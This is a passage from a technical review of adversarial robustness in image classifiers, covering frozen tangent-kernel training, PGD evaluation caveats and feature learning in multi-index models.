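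Their second theorem is that raising $w_2$ from 0 to $w_1$ always makes the correct class more likely to outscore any given wrong class under attack. But a prediction is correct only if the correct class outscores both wrong classes at once. The table shows the difference for $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, where $\varepsilon_0=0.36$.

| Radius | Shared features after training | Beats both wrong classes, $w_2=0$ | Beats a given wrong class, $w_2=w_1$ | Beats both wrong classes, $w_2=w_1$ |
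|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Kept | 84% | 92% | 87% |
| 0.4 | Dropped | 66% | 71% | 57% |

At radius 0.4, the shared features lower robust accuracy from 66% to 57%. This doesn't depend on the chosen numbers, because starting from $w_2=0$, a little weight on the shared features raises the chance that the correct class outscores both wrong classes only if $\varepsilon$ is below $\varepsilon_0$, the same threshold at which training drops them.

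The model therefore doesn't show that training discards features that would have helped. The classifier also can't overfit a limited training set, because it minimizes its average loss over the whole distribution. The evidence that training forgets shared features comes from the experiments.

### What a moving kernel can prove

A strictly lazy account, which assumes one kernel from random initialization to the end of training, can't describe these networks. The kernel changes too much in the first epochs, and under the usual schedule it changes again after epoch 100. A fixed-kernel theory could still approximate training between these two changes if it starts from the kernel learned in the first epochs.

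These results do not show that changes in the kernel make a network robust, because ordinary training also changes the kernel a lot and leaves the network with almost no robust accuracy. Li and colleagues found that networks whose random initial weights were drawn from different distributions ended up with different kernels but similar accuracy, so some differences between kernels hardly affect performance.

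The size of a kernel's movement is also a poor predictor of its effect. Loo and colleagues trained a network adversarially for ten epochs, subtracted its output at that point and continued training on clean images. Robust accuracy fell from 48.73% to 44.99% when the kernel moved by 0.014, and to 44.39% when it moved twice as far. In another run, they kept the weights' feature map linearized but let the network's normalization statistics update. The kernel moved by only 0.0012, yet robust accuracy dropped to 19.45% and clean accuracy collapsed too. Finding out which changes matter for robustness requires freezing the kernel at different points and testing what a classifier can learn from it.

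## Robust training on frozen features

Freezing a network's tangent kernel partway through training separates the features it has learned from the way it uses them. Loo and colleagues found that, in practical networks, a model trained on the frozen features can be more robust than the network that learned them, at least against PGD. Even features from clean training seemed to be enough for robustness, and a later theorem identifies data on which they provably are.

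### Two training stages

In the first stage, Loo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for up to 100 epochs, either on clean images or adversarially. Call the resulting weights $w_t$. In the second stage, they replaced the network with its linear approximation around $w_t$ and trained that for another 100 epochs. One version keeps the first network's output:

$$f_{\text{kept}}(x)=f(x;w_t)+(w-w_t)^\top\nabla_w f(x;w_t).$$

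The other version, which they call centered, subtracts it:

$$f_{\text{centered}}(x)=(w-w_t)^\top\nabla_w f(x;w_t).$$

The second stage starts at $w=w_t$, where the centered model outputs zero for every image, so the first stage can influence the model's predictions only through the frozen features. Loo and colleagues also froze the running averages in the network's normalization layers, because updating them would change the feature map.

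These features are the gradients with respect to every weight in the network, roughly 11 million in a ResNet-18. The second stage therefore has much more freedom than retraining the last layer, which has only 512 input features.

### Robust accuracy at radius 4/255

The table gives results for centered models on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The first row is ordinary adversarial training without a frozen kernel.

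| Source of the frozen kernel | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary adversarial training) | None | 81.58% | 51.77 ± 0.80% |
| Random initial weights | Clean | 34.11% | 0.00% |
| Random initial weights | Adversarial | 10.46% | 6.27 ± 4.45% |
| 10 epochs of adversarial training | Clean | 81.73% | 62.09 ± 1.76% |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | Clean | 79.65% | 55.46 ± 1.79% |
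| 100 epochs of adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.23% | 57.50 ± 1.56% |
| 100 epochs of clean training | Clean | 85.06% | 41.41 ± 9.75% |
| 100 epochs of clean training | Adversarial | 84.85% | 76.15 ± 1.91% |

With the kernel from 100 epochs of adversarial training, the second stage reached 55.46% robust accuracy using only clean images, 3.7 percentage points above ordinary adversarial training. The model must have inherited this robustness from the kernel. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure raised robust accuracy from 24.42% to 27.35%.

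The kernel from epoch 10 did better still. Between epochs 10 and 100, the adversarially trained network's own robust accuracy rose from 48.73% to 51.77%, while the accuracy of clean training on its frozen kernel fell from 62.09% to 55.46%. Longer adversarial training therefore seems to have made the features less useful for clean training. Freezing the features also mattered, since the same clean second stage ended at 45% or lower when they could change.

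Loo and colleagues suggest saving time by training adversarially for a few epochs and then switching to linearized training on clean images. Linearized training takes about twice as long as ordinary clean training, but adversarial training takes far longer.

The kernel produced by 100 epochs of clean training gave the most surprising results. The network itself had no robust accuracy, but a centered model using its features reached 41.41%, with large variation across the three runs. Adversarially training the coefficients on the same kind of kernel, whose features were learned without any attacks, gave 76.15%. This is the highest figure in the paper, and Loo and colleagues report it in their abstract as "76.1%".

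At radius 8/255, clean training on the adversarially learned kernel gave 49.15 ± 3.49%, compared with 32.29 ± 8.36% for clean training on the kernel from clean training and 35.80 ± 0.76% for ordinary adversarial training. Loo and colleagues report the same pattern for adversarial training on a frozen kernel at this radius.

The gain at 8/255 looks smaller against a better baseline. The 35.80% figure comes from a network that had already lost accuracy to robust overfitting. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a similar network reached 47.8% at its best epoch, close to the frozen kernel's 49.15%.

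### Why subtracting the first output matters

When Loo and colleagues kept the output of the clean-trained network, a clean second stage gave little or no robust accuracy. The update rule for the tangent kernel suggests why. With squared loss and small steps, the network's output after $T$ steps is approximately

$$f(x;w_T)\approx f(x;w_0)-\eta\sum_{t<T}\sum_i\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,r_i(t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ is the kernel at step $t$ and $r_i(t)$ is the error on training point $i$. A kernel contributes only as much as there is error left to correct. If the errors halved every epoch, the kernels of the first five epochs would do 97% of the fitting, and a kernel that became robust at epoch 30 would have almost no effect on the output.

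Loo and colleagues propose this explanation for clean training, where the early kernels are not robust and the later ones are. In support, they found that the second stage's correction was very small from about epoch 30 onwards when they kept the first network's output. Subtracting the output restores the errors to full size, so the late kernel has to fit the labels by itself.

Like the paired neurons in Gao and colleagues' convergence proof, the subtraction removes an unwanted function and keeps the features. Here the unwanted function comes from a trained network that classifies clean images well, whereas in Wang and colleagues' fragility theorem for lazy networks it comes from the random starting weights.

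### How reliable the PGD results are

All these robustness figures come from $\ell_\infty$ PGD. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD was designed for networks trained in the usual way and is unproven against linearized or centered ones. They report no tests with AutoAttack or black-box attacks, so the true robust accuracy could be much lower.

The 76.15% result needs this check most, because the attack lowers that model's accuracy by only 8.7 percentage points, compared with 29.8 points for ordinary adversarial training. It is also odd that features from clean training should support so much more robustness than features from adversarial training. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they speculate that learning the overall structure first may help, or that training is more stable when only the coefficients change.

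Alternatively, the outputs may be too large for PGD to work properly. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the tangent kernel grew orders of magnitude larger in clean training than in adversarial training, and a larger kernel produces larger outputs at the same learning rate. If the correct class's output exceeds the others by 110, the other classes get probabilities of about $10^{-48}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then vanishes, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the outputs by a constant before running the attack would be an easy way to test this conjecture.

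The transfer experiments are consistent with either explanation. Adversarial examples made for centered models did little damage to fully trained networks, which Loo and colleagues take as a sign that the two use different features. But weak transfer would also be likely if PGD had failed to find good adversarial examples for the centered models.

Other defences with frozen components have looked stronger than they were. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a trainable front end attached to a frozen classifier. The combined model was fully differentiable and unusually resistant to gradient attacks, but the evidence suggested gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but attacks fail to find them by following the gradients.

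*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) discusses a classifier head trained on the frozen features of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. An earlier paper reported 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for one configuration, but a simple attack that accounts for the model's randomness can reduce this to 17.3%. The centered models don't have this randomness, so this flaw does not apply to them.

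### Fixed features before and after training

A lazy network and a centered model are both linear in a fixed feature map, but the two maps come from different weights:

$$\phi_0(x)=\nabla_w f(x;w_0),\qquad \phi_t(x)=\nabla_w f(x;w_t).$$

Only $\phi_t$ depends on the images and labels used in the first stage. Calling both "fixed features" is correct, but it hides this difference.

Theorems that require only a linear model apply to both. For example, if the loss is convex in the output, the robust training loss is convex in the coefficients, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. The regret argument of Gao and colleagues then works without extreme width, since the centered model is exactly linear in its coefficients.

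Theorems about random features do not extend to learned ones. Wang and colleagues' fragility proof relies on the large gradient of a random starting function, and Allen-Zhu and Li's kernel lower bound applies only to features computed with random weights. In Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse-coding model, the features from clean training could support a robust classifier. The 76.15% result would be a practical counterpart to this if it held under stronger attacks.

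The results with the random initial kernel are a poor guide to what initial features can do. Clean training on this kernel reached 34.11% clean accuracy, while the lazy networks of Chizat and colleagues reached 56.7% and 61.7%. Adversarial training gave 10.46%, which is about chance. Fu and Wang used the kernel of an infinitely wide three-layer convolutional network and got 26.79% robust accuracy at twice the radius. The finite initial kernel may therefore have failed partly because the coefficients were hard to train.

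Hand-chosen kernels also show that features can be robust without being learned. Yadav and colleagues took 388 FashionMNIST images (small pictures of clothing) that all their models classified correctly, and searched for the smallest successful attack on each. For the median image, a Gaussian kernel classifier trained on clean data withstood a larger perturbation than two adversarially trained networks did.

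Initial and learned kernels also differ in their adversarial examples. Loo and colleagues found that examples made for the initial kernel did not transfer at all to fully trained networks. They suggest that theories based on random weights may not describe adversarial examples in practical networks.

### When clean training finds the right directions

In one setting, clean feature learning followed by robust tuning of the last layer is provably enough. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, studied regression problems in which the expected label depends on only $k$ directions of a $d$-dimensional input:

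$$\mathbb E[y\mid x]=g(Ux).$$

The $k$ rows of $U$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. This is a multi-index model, or a single-index model if $k=1$. The attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The adversarial risk $\mathrm{AR}(f)$ is the expected squared error under the worst allowed perturbation.

The main assumption is that the label and the $k$ target coordinates are jointly independent of the remaining coordinates. For example, this holds if the input is a standard Gaussian vector and the label is $g(Ux)$ plus independent noise.

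Under this assumption, a predictor never needs the remaining coordinates. Write $x=(z,x')$, where $z=Ux$ and $x'$ contains the rest. Given any predictor $f$, average out $x'$ to get $h(z)=\mathbb E_{x'}[f(z,x')]$. Then

$$\mathrm{AR}(f)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{z,y}\Big[\max_{\|s\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{x'}\big(f(z+s,x')-y\big)^2\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{z,y}\Big[\max_{\|s\|\le\varepsilon}\big(h(z+s)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

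The first inequality holds because we restrict the attacker to changing only the target coordinates and to choosing the change $s$ without seeing $x'$. The second holds because an average of squares is at least the square of the average. The last expression is the adversarial risk of $h(Ux)$, since this predictor ignores $x'$ and an attacker gains nothing by changing it. Averaging out the other coordinates therefore never increases a predictor's adversarial risk.

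A simple case is $y=x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. The predictor $x_1+0.5x_2$ makes errors on clean inputs and lets the attacker change its output through $x_2$ as well as $x_1$. Averaging it over $x_2$ leaves $x_1$, which fixes both problems.

For the result to hold, clean training only has to find the $k$ target directions, which don't have to be robust features. Robust tuning of the last layer can then favour any robust ones among them.

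### How many samples the two stages need

The algorithm of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues trains a network with one hidden layer. It first uses clean training to find hidden weights that cover the target directions. It then freezes these weights, draws random biases and fits the output weights by minimizing the robust training loss on fresh samples.

The number of samples for the second stage does not depend on $d$. Let $\nu$ be the allowed gap from the best possible adversarial risk. If the competing predictors are polynomials of fixed degree, the second stage needs on the order of

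$$\frac{\max(1,\varepsilon)^{4(q+1)}}{\nu^2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors. Here $q=1$ for ReLU networks competing with quadratic polynomials. With $\nu=0.1$ and a radius of at most 1, this is about 100 samples before constants. Doubling the radius from 1 to 2 multiplies it by 256.

For a much broader class of smooth predictors, the bound is far larger, though it still doesn't grow with the input dimension. Ignoring constants, it is about $10^{12}$ samples even with one target direction, $\nu=0.1$, a radius of 1 and a best possible risk of at most 0.1.

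The first stage needs as many samples as it does in ordinary learning. With standard Gaussian inputs, a polynomial target and a fixed tolerance, the total number of samples grows like $d$ for a single direction and like $d^2$ for several. At $d=784$, that is 784 and about 615,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. It is an open question whether gradient training can learn several directions with order $d$ samples. Other single-index targets can require more samples in the first stage.

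When the target depends on several directions, the first stage needs just one gradient step. The algorithm removes the average and the linear trend from the labels, then takes a step in which weight decay exactly cancels the starting hidden weights, leaving only the gradient. The gradient points approximately into the target subspace if the target curves along all $k$ directions. This is the opposite of lazy training, because the random starting weights affect the new weights only through the gradient.

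The guarantee assumes that the second stage finds the best output weights. The robust training loss is convex in those weights, but finding the worst perturbation is hard in general. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave this computational question open, though projecting the inputs onto the learned subspace at least reduces the search for the perturbation from $d$ dimensions to $k$.

In simulations with 100 input coordinates, 100 neurons and a radius of 1, they compared this approach with adversarial training of all layers from random weights. Starting from clean-trained hidden weights gave a considerably lower adversarial test error, whether they froze those weights or kept training them. Each step used new samples, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain why adversarial training from random weights did worse. On this kind of data, attacking the inputs from the start of training seems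 to interfere with learning the right directions.

### Useful features outside the target directions

Independence makes any feature computed from $x'$ alone useless for predicting the label. It therefore rules out the case where several features predict the same label, which is probably common in images. If an input contains both a useful non-robust feature and a separate robust one, clean training may learn only the non-robust one. Robust tuning of the last layer then can't recover the robust feature, because the hidden layer has discarded it.

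Suppose $y=x_1$, where $x_1$ is a standard Gaussian, and $x_2=10x_1+e$ with independent standard Gaussian noise $e$. The label depends only on $x_1$ once both coordinates are known, so this is still a single-index model. But $x_2$ is correlated with the label, which violates the assumption. At a radius of 0.5, the two natural predictors compare as follows:

| Predictor | Clean squared error | Largest change by the attacker | Adversarial risk |
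|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $x_2/10$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Clean training with enough data learns $x_1$, because it has no clean error. Freezing that direction excludes $x_2$, whose adversarial risk is about twelve times lower. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear predictors and correlated Gaussian inputs, the most robust weights usually don't point in the target direction.

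The same problem is worse in the patch data of Li and Li, because a hidden layer frozen after clean training contains almost no robust features.

The theorem also depends on the attack being bounded in the Euclidean norm. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the best linear weights can be the target weights with the same amount subtracted from the absolute value of every entry. A target direction of $(0.8,0.6)$ might then give weights of $(0.7,0.5)$, which point in a different direction. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the $\ell_\infty$ experiments of Loo and colleagues, even apart from the difference between last-layer features and tangent features.

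### Clean training first in practical networks

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also tested the order of training on MNIST, using a convolutional network and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They compared 11 epochs of adversarial training with 10 clean epochs followed by 10 adversarial ones. The two schedules used about the same total compute.

| Radius | Adversarial training only | Clean training first |
|---|---|---|
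| 0.2 | 91 ± 1% | 93.80 ± 0.09% |
| 0.3 | 82 ± 2% | 87.2 ± 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 69 ± 2% | 75.3 ± 0.6% |

Clean training helped at every radius, but the adversarial stage retrained the whole network, so the experiment isn't a test of frozen features. Both runs were also short, and the advantage might shrink with longer training.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, tested the same order on several datasets and architectures. They report comparable or better robustness in less time, with training costs 8–25% lower. Their method also continues with adversarial training of all layers, so it supports clean training as a starting point, not as a source of finished features. (In *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025) study a different kind of robustness, against corrupted labels instead of perturbed inputs.)

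Training only a last layer seems to make adversarial training more stable. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that one-step FGSM training of only a linear classifier on existing features stayed stable up to a radius of 32/255. This fits Loo and colleagues' suggestion that separating the two stages avoids some instability. But the 2025 paper also notes that high robustness on a new task still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning.

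*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial pretraining lets a sufficiently deep linear transformer adapt robustly to new tasks from clean examples, without further training, while standard pretraining does not, even with unlimited data. In the multi-index theorem, clean feature learning is enough only because the second stage is adversarial. Here the second stage uses only clean data, so the two results don't conflict.

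In real image networks, the last hidden layer's clean-trained features may be too limited for robust tuning. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* found that a linear classifier on diffusion features was not competitively robust unless the representation was trained robustly. In *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), 12 principal components captured 95% of the variance in the last hidden layer of a clean-trained ResNet-18, compared with 143 after adversarial training at 8/255. Low-variance directions can still carry useful information, but a new last layer has far fewer features than the millions of tangent features in Loo and colleagues' second stage.
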